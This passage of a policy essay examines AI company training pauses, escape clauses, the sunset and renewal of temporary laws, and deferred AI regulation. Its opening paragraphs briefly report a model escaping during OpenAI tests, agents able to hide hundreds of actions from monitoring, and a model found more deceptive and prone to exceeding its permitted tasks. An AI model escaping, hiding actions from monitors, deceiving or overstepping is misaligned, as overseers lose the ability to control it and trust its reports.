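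The model that escaped may not have been part of the restarted run. But OpenAI had announced tighter isolation from the internet in August, and the September tests still revealed ways around its defences, so it would have been too optimistic to conclude in late August that the reason for the pause was gone. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, also found weaknesses, and reported that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

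OpenAI said the pauses brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company also gave up a launch after its own tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. So OpenAI will stop without waiting for its rivals, at least right after an incident or a bad test result. But it set no date and published no standard for restarting, so nobody outside the company could have predicted how long it would hold back.

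### Anthropic's three measures

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic delayed its training without an incident to prompt it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. The security work is meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

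Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October. Tech Trenches found the delay among the risks to investors, where Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft. Tech Trenches thinks Anthropic presented the same fact as a risk before the listing and as leadership on safety afterwards. But the filing also makes the delay more believable, because Anthropic announced the decision before November, when training was supposed to start, and so can't have invented it later to explain a late start.

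Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead over a rival, or between about an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over a Chinese developer. These fractions assume, incorrectly, that the whole company stops work for six weeks.

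A delay that is expensive for Anthropic may still give the world very little extra time. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the gain at two to three days. The expense makes the promise evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but the delay's safety benefit depends on how much time it gains.

METR's findings about Anthropic can support either side. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks a year ago, so a real halt would forfeit more progress. But METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, and existing models can keep helping researchers while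 pretraining is on hold.

It isn't clear that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches explains that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes it hard to say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. Anthropic had also released two new models on 9 November, so it still had something new to sell.

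Critics' main objection is that Anthropic judges its own compliance. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked how anyone could tell the delay from a normal cycle, in which the company spends the weeks after pretraining refining the model. Another replied that after such a public statement, a fake pause would be outrageous enough for someone inside the company to expose it. The case of OpenAI's superalignment team gives that reply some support, because insiders did talk, but they did so only after months, when a six-week delay would already be over.

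Another commenter doubted that Amodei would fake a pause, except perhaps in the last few months before superintelligence, because he would lose trust for very little gain. That exception is the problem of the known last month again. Concern for its reputation gives a company reason to keep a promise as long as it expects to need that reputation later, so this reason may be weakest when breaking the promise would do the most harm.

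Anthropic's second measure is to hold back the general release of some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. This measure has no date, but it has a precedent. Anthropic held back Mythos, its model most capable of hacking, from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The hold ended when Anthropic released what Axios calls a safer version. However, holding back a release doesn't entirely prevent access to a model. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

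Customers will notice when a model goes on sale, but they can't observe the third measure, the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research aimed at making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", though Anthropic may use the model for alignment, security and safety work from the first day.

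That exemption makes sense, because safety researchers need to study a new model, but somebody has to check which work qualifies. An experiment on how to train a model to follow instructions, for instance, could make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches notes that the company decides whether such work counts as safety research. The essay suggests that an evaluator could make that decision, but doesn't say that anyone counts the 14 days or publishes a log of what the new model did during them.

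As of early December 2026, the delay has weeks left to run, and outsiders will have little evidence to judge it by when it ends. If Anthropic starts in January, the security work may have succeeded, or the company may have lowered its standard. Extending the delay, which WPXI says Anthropic will do if progress falls short, would be better evidence that the standard matters, because the company would lose more time.

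The essay also makes an undated promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice this and act on it. The promise states no test for when that point has arrived, so it depends on people whose business is building AI deciding that they must stop.

### Clauses that let a company out

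Some companies state in advance when they may set a promise aside. Such an escape clause can make the promise more believable, because few people expect a company to keep waiting no matter how far ahead its rivals get, but it can also leave the company committed to very little.

Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down applied only if every rival slowed down too. That condition protects the company from holding back alone, which is the worst outcome in the two-developer game. It also means Anthropic gives up nothing by making the pledge, so the pledge is weak evidence of what the company would be willing to lose. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the November delay, by contrast, doesn't depend on rivals.

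A developer can make a serious argument for refusing to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer who thinks rapid AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if its own company does it, but only 60% if anyone else does. If it stopped, it would leave the work to companies it trusts less, which in its view would make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop alone, even though they might all prefer a general halt.

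In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor does without them. The clause applies to a commitment already in force. OpenAI says that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

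These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to copy competitors. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had made the public acknowledgement, but the company would judge the risks itself. 80,000 Hours objects more broadly that each company sets its own danger thresholds, assesses its own models against them and can change the thresholds whenever it likes.

A firm promise can also become conditional over time, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran the required safety measures. It already let the company loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous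 level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Time reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular risk reports and public safety goals, which gave outsiders more information, but the policy no longer specified when the company would have to stop.

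The old policy allowed for amendments, so Anthropic broke no rule by changing it. But that also meant the promise to pause would last only as long as the company had reasons to keep it. Anthropic withdrew the promise after less than two and a half years, when competition was growing, even though people had relied on it.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed its next model because its alignment and security weren't good enough. This was close to what the 2023 policy would have required. Anthropic was evidently still willing to pause, but it no longer promised to, so rivals and legislators can't count on it pausing again.

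### Scoring the companies

Case histories like these over-represent promises that made news. Researchers have also tried to score companies systematically, starting with the voluntary commitments that seven of them made to the White House in July 2023 and nine others joined later. The eight commitments included testing models before release and protecting their weights. They had no end date, but the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

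Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

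A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would get the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, since details can help thieves. Wang and co-authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify. Scores also depend on which promises a study includes. OpenAI scored high, but the eight promises didn't include its superalignment pledge, which it made in the same month.

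The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, later ran a broader exercise. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+. A company that promised little can get a poor grade without breaking any promise. Neither exercise tests whether a company sticks to a date when doing so becomes expensive.

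Promises to publish something by a deadline are much easier to check, though they usually demand less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's was a draft, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could point this out without access to xAI's offices or computers. The company published a new version in August.

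## How repeated extensions make temporary measures permanent

AI companies' promises to wait have mostly risked ending too soon. With temporary laws, the more common worry is that legislators will keep extending them until nobody expects them to end.

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government's growth since the late nineteenth century. In a war or a depression, the government takes on new powers and spends more. Afterwards it gives up much of this but not all, so it ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. The US ended price controls and closed the agencies that ran war production within a few years of 1945, but it still collects income tax through the wage deductions that Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the war. Governments can also revive old emergency powers.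 In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with wartime enemies.

### How a measure becomes hard to end

Suppose a legislature sets up a three-year licensing scheme for large AI training runs. The agency hires inspectors and buys monitoring equipment, and AI companies hire compliance staff and adapt their software. By the time the scheme comes up for renewal, the agency and the companies have already spent this money and can't recover it by ending the scheme.

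Suppose the scheme cost 30 units to set up and costs 10 a year to run, and three more years would bring benefits of 35. Starting it from scratch for those three years would cost 60, so nobody would do it. Extending it costs only 30, so the extension is worthwhile.

Now suppose the benefits fall to 25, and closing the scheme would cost 10 in redundancy pay and cancelled contracts. The legislature should close it, because extending it loses 5 and only postpones the closing cost of 10. But a legislator who looks no further than the next expiry date compares a loss of 5 with a loss of 10, votes to extend, and faces the same comparison three years later.

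The scheme will also have gained defenders, including companies that opposed it at first but have since paid to comply, a cost any new rival would still face.

People without a stake in a measure also get used to it. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy that would let the security service use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. The policy was approved by 59% when it was described as new and 75% when it was described as already in force, with about the same effect for six months as for five years. Respondents were also about as willing to make an existing policy permanent as to extend it for a limited time. They weren't told whether it had worked, though some may have taken its existence as a sign that it had.

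In another of their experiments, participants could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary terms. Only 17.5% approved it permanently, but another 44% accepted it for a limited time. Most of those chose the shortest term, whether that was six months or a year. People who would reject a permanent policy may therefore accept a temporary one, and once it is in force, more people will support keeping it.

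These were ordinary citizens answering a survey about a single policy, but some legislators reason the same way. In *The political turmoil*, Kotler Hadari (2020) quotes the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who found members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, saying they would oppose a law if it were permanent but could support it as a temporary one. When the law comes up for extension, he says, they tell themselves they have already approved it once.

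Legislators can also make an extension hard to oppose by attaching it to a bill that has to pass. In December 2023, Congress used the annual defence bill to extend Section 702, a surveillance law. In late 2026, some members wanted to use a must-pass bill again. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), reform groups object that legislators would have to choose between passing the defence bill and ending warrantless searches of Americans' data, with no separate vote on the searches.

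Bundling also leaves less time to examine each measure. The German state of Hesse normally gives its laws a term of seven years. In 2025, its government sent the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, a single bill to extend ten expiring laws with slight changes or none. The parliament referred the bill to its legal affairs committee on 24 June. According to the committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2025), the committee took it up the same day and recommended passing it unchanged. Ministries may have reviewed each law beforehand, but the committee can't have spent long on any of them. A 2023 bill had extended seven laws in the same way.

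Case studies summarised by Motsenok and colleagues found that legislatures often extended counterterrorism laws without new information or further debate. Kotler Hadari writes that the Israeli government sometimes presents its data on the morning of the debate. During the pandemic, the Knesset let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days, then extended the law until January 2021.

### Why legislators may prefer short terms

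A company that has won a permanent tax break has little reason to keep courting the legislators who granted it. If the tax break expires every two years, the company has to keep lobbying for renewal, and legislators can expect campaign donations or other favours each time. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar makes this argument in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). Viswanathan likewise argues in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (2007) that uncertainty about renewal lets legislators extract benefits from lobbyists.

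The US Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times, let it lapse for a year in the 1990s and made it permanent only in 2015. *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) counts over fifty tax provisions that Congress had neither made permanent nor repealed.

But budget rules could also explain the short terms. Official estimates count the cost of a tax cut only until it expires, so a two-year cut looks cheap even if everyone expects an extension. Viswanathan concludes that Congress has used end dates to get around these rules and pass laws that are permanent in practice. Congress has used this method for large tax cuts as well as small tax breaks. Most tax sunsets were minor until 2001, when Congress passed a huge tax cut due to end in 2010, as Gale and Orszag (2003) describe in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*. Congress extended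 it for two years and then made most of it permanent.

Gersen, by contrast, expects the same dependence to keep companies honest. Whether frequent renewals produce honest information or campaign donations probably depends on what legislators ask for.

If a law restricts companies instead of favouring them, they will lobby to let it lapse. Short terms could therefore cause a limit on AI training to end too early as easily as to last too long.

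### The arithmetic of renewal

If a measure has a 90% chance of renewal at each expiry date, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being renewed five times in a row. With three-year terms, five renewals would keep it in force for 18 years. So even when each extension looks very likely, there is a 41% chance that the measure ends at one of the first five expiry dates.

A ratchet makes each renewal likelier than the last. If qₖ is the chance that the measure lapses at its k-th renewal, the chance that it survives n renewals is

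(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The table compares a constant risk with two that shrink. In every case, the risk of a lapse starts at 10%.

| Renewals survived | Risk stays at 10% | Risk shrinks slowly (1/10, 1/11, 1/12, …) | Risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% | 81% |
| 20 | 12% | 31% | 81% |

If a measure faces the same risk of ending at every renewal, it is certain to end eventually. If the risk shrinks slowly, the measure is still certain to end, but it takes longer. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at each renewal, about 81% of measures never end. The difference depends on whether the risks add up to a finite total. When they halve, they never add up to more than 0.2, however many renewals there are. A measure can therefore become permanent in practice without anyone voting to make it so, and nearly all the risk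 of it ending comes at the first few renewals.

The Israeli survey suggests a different pattern, with a single jump in support once a measure is in force and no clear rise after that. If renewals worked this way, the chance of a lapse would fall once and then stay the same, so the measure would still end eventually. However, the survey captures only habit, and an agency may keep adding staff and suppliers for years.

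Shorter terms protect less against overstay than the number of renewal votes would suggest, because a one-year extension is usually easier to pass than a three-year one. If every renewal had a 90% chance of passing, whatever its length, a measure with one-year terms would have a 31% chance of lasting 12 years, since it would have to pass 11 votes. A measure with three-year terms would have to pass only three and would have a 73% chance.

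### How often temporary measures end

A study of temporary laws passed by Israel's Knesset found that most have expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*). Temporary laws also made up a growing share of new legislation, from 3.5% in the first Knesset to 15.4% in the nineteenth.

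A law can expire after several extensions, so the finding doesn't mean that most temporary laws ended on their original dates. A count also weights every law equally. Kotler Hadari mentions both a temporary law that let hunters thin out Israel's crows and the state of emergency that Israel declared in 1948 and has extended ever since. Most temporary laws could expire while the ones that matter most for people's rights continue.

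Under Texas's 1977 sunset law, most state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them, usually for 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mainly of legislators, reviews each agency first. By the commission's count, the legislature had abolished more than 90 agencies by the early 2020s, about 40 of them outright and the rest by moving their work elsewhere. The commission reviews roughly 20 to 30 agencies every two years, so well under a tenth of reviews have ended in outright abolition. This is close to the 90% renewal chance in the example above. Reviews can still have an effect when an agency survives, because the legislature often changes how an agency works when it renews it.

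Hesse's bills can't be used to calculate a comparable rate, because they list the laws the government wanted to extend but not those it let lapse. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the government had to report every year on laws that were about to expire. *Abschaffung der Befristung von Normen einschließlich Berichtspflichten* (Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2012), a parliamentary question with the government's answer, describes these reports as giving a short proposal for each law, such as extending it through a collective bill, with a brief justification.

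The Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, compared states in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* and found that sunsets on agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied widely between states. It recommends staggered waves of intensive reviews to recreate the discipline that a new sunset law initially brings, which suggests that this discipline tends to fade.

### Three temporary measures and how they ended

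#### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners end up in a database that the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an end date in 2012, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with short stopgap extensions in between.

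These renewals had practical effects. Since 2024, analysts have needed approval and a written justification to search for Americans' communications. But in March 2026, the court that oversees the programme objected to search filters that let analysts get around those rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The government had still not published the ruling in late October, more than a month after the legal deadline, so the public couldn't read it while Congress debated renewal.

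In April 2026, five-year and 18-month extensions failed. Congress instead passed a ten-day extension, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and then a 45-day extension. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes a longer bill with modest reforms that had no chance in the Senate because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. On 11 June, the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. The law lapsed the next day.

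Surveillance under FISA Section 702 continued after the law lapsed because the court approves it for a year at a time, and its March approval lasts until March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wants a renewal soon, so that companies don't refuse to comply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to put a renewal in the defence bill.

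#### Duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films and software. The moratorium lapsed at a failed conference in Seattle in 1999, but ministers revived it two years later and then kept extending it, usually for two years at a time.

At a March 2026 WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted a five-year extension of the moratorium on e-commerce duties. India and other developing countries objected to losing customs revenue, which Business Standard's *WTO talks conclude, no consensus on extension of ecommerce duty moratorium* (2026) puts at about $10 billion a year for developing countries. A compromise seemed close until Brazil blocked it in protest at the lack of progress in separate agriculture talks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO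 talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026).

WTO decisions need consensus, so each member can trade its consent to an extension for concessions elsewhere. For more than two decades the members agreed on terms for extending the moratorium, but then they failed to agree and it expired on 30 March. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council took no decision on reviving it at a meeting in October.

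The lapse allows governments to charge duties but doesn't require them to. According to Deccan Chronicle's *WTO MC14 Ends Without Deal as E-Commerce Moratorium Lapses* (2026), 66 members went ahead with a separate e-commerce agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a dispute over that agreement's standing in the WTO.

#### The H5N1 pause

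In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments to give governments time to discuss the risks. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February, the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date.

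They ended it in January 2013, after just over a year. They argued that several countries had by then decided under what conditions the work could continue. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, were to wait until the US government had done the same.

The pause lasted about six times as long as promised but didn't become permanent. It had created no agency or suppliers that would gain from an extension, and the people who decided whether to extend it were the ones whose experiments had stopped. An AI company that extends its own training delay is in a similar position, so its delay is unlikely to become permanent through habit. A licensing agency would have much more to gain from an extension.

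### Telling a ratchet from a justified renewal

Six months before the American assault weapons ban lapsed in September 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it through an amendment to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The Senate then rejected the whole bill by 90 votes to 8. Tying the renewal to something else helped defeat it, as happened with Section 702 and the e-commerce moratorium in 2026.

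The ban also lacked most of the features that lead to repeated extensions. It had no agency of its own, it exempted weapons that people already owned, and manufacturers had little to lose from its end because they could sell the banned models again. A study for the Justice Department by the criminologist Christopher Koper (2004) had concluded that renewing the ban would have at most a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure. The ban's lapse was consistent with that finding but may not have resulted from it.

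The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule raised a broader objection to the ratchet in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They asked why government powers should rise in a crisis but not fall afterwards, and pointed out that American governments have given up many emergency powers once the danger passed. Higgs's history doesn't fully resolve this objection, because it covers only one country and governments have also grown in countries with different crises. The ratchet seems most plausible where a measure funds organisations that can defend it, and least plausible where the measure mainly restrains people who are free to lobby against it.

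Repeated renewal may mean that a measure works. The US government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). If that is true, Congress had a good reason to renew the law several times, but the figure doesn't show whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans.

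A rising renewal rate doesn't prove that extensions make laws harder to end, either. Suppose half of a legislature's temporary laws are useful and have a 99% chance of renewal each time, while the other half are not useful and have a 60% chance. At the first renewal, about 80% of the laws are renewed. By the fifth, most of the useless laws have expired, so about 94% of the remaining laws are renewed, even though each law's chance of renewal has not changed.

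A better test is whether useless measures lapse more often than useful ones. If laws with poor evaluations survive as often as those with good ones, the reviews are a formality. Bar-Siman-Tov therefore wants every temporary law to say who will measure its effects and report to parliament before a vote on extension. These reports would also help outsiders judge a single renewal, especially if legislators had the results in time and voted on the measure separately.

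The reasons people give for an extension also matter. The argument that large training runs are still dangerous could have justified creating the licensing scheme in the first place, whereas the argument that the agency has just hired 200 inspectors could not. The disruption from ending the scheme can still justify a short extension while the agency winds down, but not repeated extensions.

Even a vote to renew on good evidence may reveal little about the measure's merits. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return after a lapse. They may renew a poor measure if they can't accept that policy, or let a good one lapse if they can. Both 2026 lapses fit this account, because surveillance could continue for nine months and no duties took effect automatically. For the same reason, neither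 lapse has yet tested whether the world is worse off without the measure.

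## AI laws with end dates and moving start dates

Few laws written specifically for AI are old enough to have reached an end date. California let a limit on police use of AI lapse on schedule, while the French government has repeatedly asked parliament to extend a trial of AI surveillance. More often, legislators have moved an AI law's start date, and companies have prepared for duties that didn't take effect when planned.

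### Temporary rules for police cameras

In October 2019, California banned its police from using facial recognition on body cameras or their footage. The law, AB 1215, took effect on 1 January 2020 and expired on 1 January 2023. An earlier version of the bill had no end date, but its supporters accepted a three-year limit. The American Civil Liberties Union had helped their case by running photographs of the state's 120 legislators through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 26 of them with people who had been arrested.

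California's ban had some effect, since San Diego shut down a police facial recognition programme just before it began. But Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had already said in June 2019 that it wouldn't put facial recognition in its cameras. A 2022 bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate, and a 2023 bill to bring it back until 2027 didn't become law either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that recognise faces. The ban therefore expired before the main supplier had a product to sell. People who wanted the ban can fairly say it lapsed too early, though its opponents could answer that legislators can now judge a real product.

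A French law of May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let the authorities run AI software on camera footage at large sporting and cultural events until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games closed. Because the law granted a permission, its end date was supposed to protect the public from the police. The software could look for eight kinds of incident, including abandoned objects, crowd surges and fires, but the law ruled out facial recognition. The National Assembly approved the bill by 400 votes to 73.

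Officials supported extending the trial before the committee evaluating it had reported. The Paris police chief told deputies in September 2024 that he favoured an extension, and a week later the government said it wanted to use the method more widely. The committee then found very uneven results. The software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas, for example, but much less reliable at detecting abandoned objects.

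Parliament nevertheless added an extension to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the bill as first introduced. By then, the trial had expired. The government put the extension into its next Olympic bill, for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, with an end date of 31 December 2027. The Senate approved that bill in June 2025. The new end date falls more than two years before the Games open, so if the Olympics are the reason for the software, another extension request is to be expected.

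Police in both places wanted to use the technology. Californian police only had to wait for the ban to lapse, whereas French police needed parliament to act.

### Start dates that keep moving

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, and the duties for general-purpose models both started on time, in February and August 2025 respectively. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make human oversight possible.

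In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November, the Commission proposed a delay. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act originally set.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a broad AI law in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. In August 2025, legislators couldn't agree on a rewrite and postponed the start instead. Less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people, so the original duties never applied to anyone. The company xAI and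 the US Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

| Duties | First start date | Later start date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
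| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Not yet started |
| EU, high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Not yet started |
| Colorado, 2024 law | 1 February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Replaced on 14 May 2026 |

People stop believing a law's start date if it is repeatedly deferred, just as they stop believing an end date that is repeatedly extended. Suppose a company can prepare for a new law at a cost of 10. If it doesn't prepare and the law starts on time, rushed work and fines will cost it 25. Preparing is worthwhile only if the law has at least a 40% chance of starting on time, because 40% of 25 is 10.

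Before the first deferral, the company might put p at 0.9 and prepare. After two deferrals, it might put p at 0.3 and wait. A competitor that prepared has already spent 10, and much of that money is wasted if the legislature then replaces the law, as Colorado did. Even if the law eventually starts unchanged, the competitor has paid earlier than it needed to. Companies that took the date seriously do worse than those that ignored it, and they will take this into account when the legislature announces its next date.

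Each deferral also makes another more likely, because the more companies have put off preparing, the more disruption an on-time start would cause. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example describes the same problem, with houses in place of unprepared companies. A legislature that announces a firm date wants everyone to prepare, but if few do, it will prefer to postpone the date when it arrives. Companies that foresee this may spend their money on lobbying for a delay instead of on compliance.

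In one respect, repeatedly deferring a law's start date is worse for the people it is meant to protect than repeatedly extending its end date, because they have no protection under the law until it takes effect.

A delay can also have permanent effects. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The Commission's proposal moved this cut-off along with the start date. A recruitment tool launched in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but with the later cut-off it could stay outside the rules for years if its maker made no significant design changes.

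The EU had a reason to wait, because the European bodies writing technical standards for the Act had missed their deadline, and without those standards companies would find it harder to show that they complied. The Commission first proposed starting the duties a set time after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. Legislators instead made that the fixed start date, which is easier to plan around. But if the standards are late again, companies can use the same argument for another delay.

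A deferral is more credible when legislators say what work must be finished in the meantime and who must do it. The EU could at least cite the missing standards. Colorado's first delay only gave legislators more time to negotiate over a law they had already failed to rewrite.

### A shorter freeze as the price of a deal

Members of the US Congress have used end dates to bargain over who may regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Hung (2026) uses a Portland ordinance to ask what happens to local rules when a federal statute could silence "any local voice" for that long.

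Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the freeze with exemptions, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter term. Their draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), would bar states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, a federal override known as preemption. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on civil rights, would still apply.

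In return, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow safety plans and hire licensed auditors. They could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes these duties and the shorter freeze as an attempt to make the trade-off politically workable.

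Gersen's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the sponsors conceded. If each year matters 90% as much as the one before, a ten-year freeze is worth about 6.5 times its first year to the companies that benefit, and a three-year freeze is worth about 2.7 times. By this measure, the sponsors gave up more than half the value of the 2025 freeze.

Some critics don't see limiting the freeze to three years as much of a concession. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In effect, he is using a different discount rate. If the next few years matter most, and each year counts half as much as the one before, a permanent freeze is worth twice as much as its first year alone. A three-year freeze is worth 1.75 times as much as that first year, so it would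 give the companies seven-eighths of the value of a permanent one.

### When the freeze and the duties expire together

The draft's three-year clock covers much more than the freeze.

| Part of the June 2026 draft | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on state laws about AI development | On enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Large developers' duty to publish and follow a safety plan | Within a year of enactment | Three years after enactment |
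| Independent audits, at least twice a year | Within a year of enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Protection for whistleblowers | On enactment | No end date |

Trahan's office published a *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft and a set of *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Both mention an end date only for the freeze, so anyone who relied on them would mistakenly think the audits were permanent.

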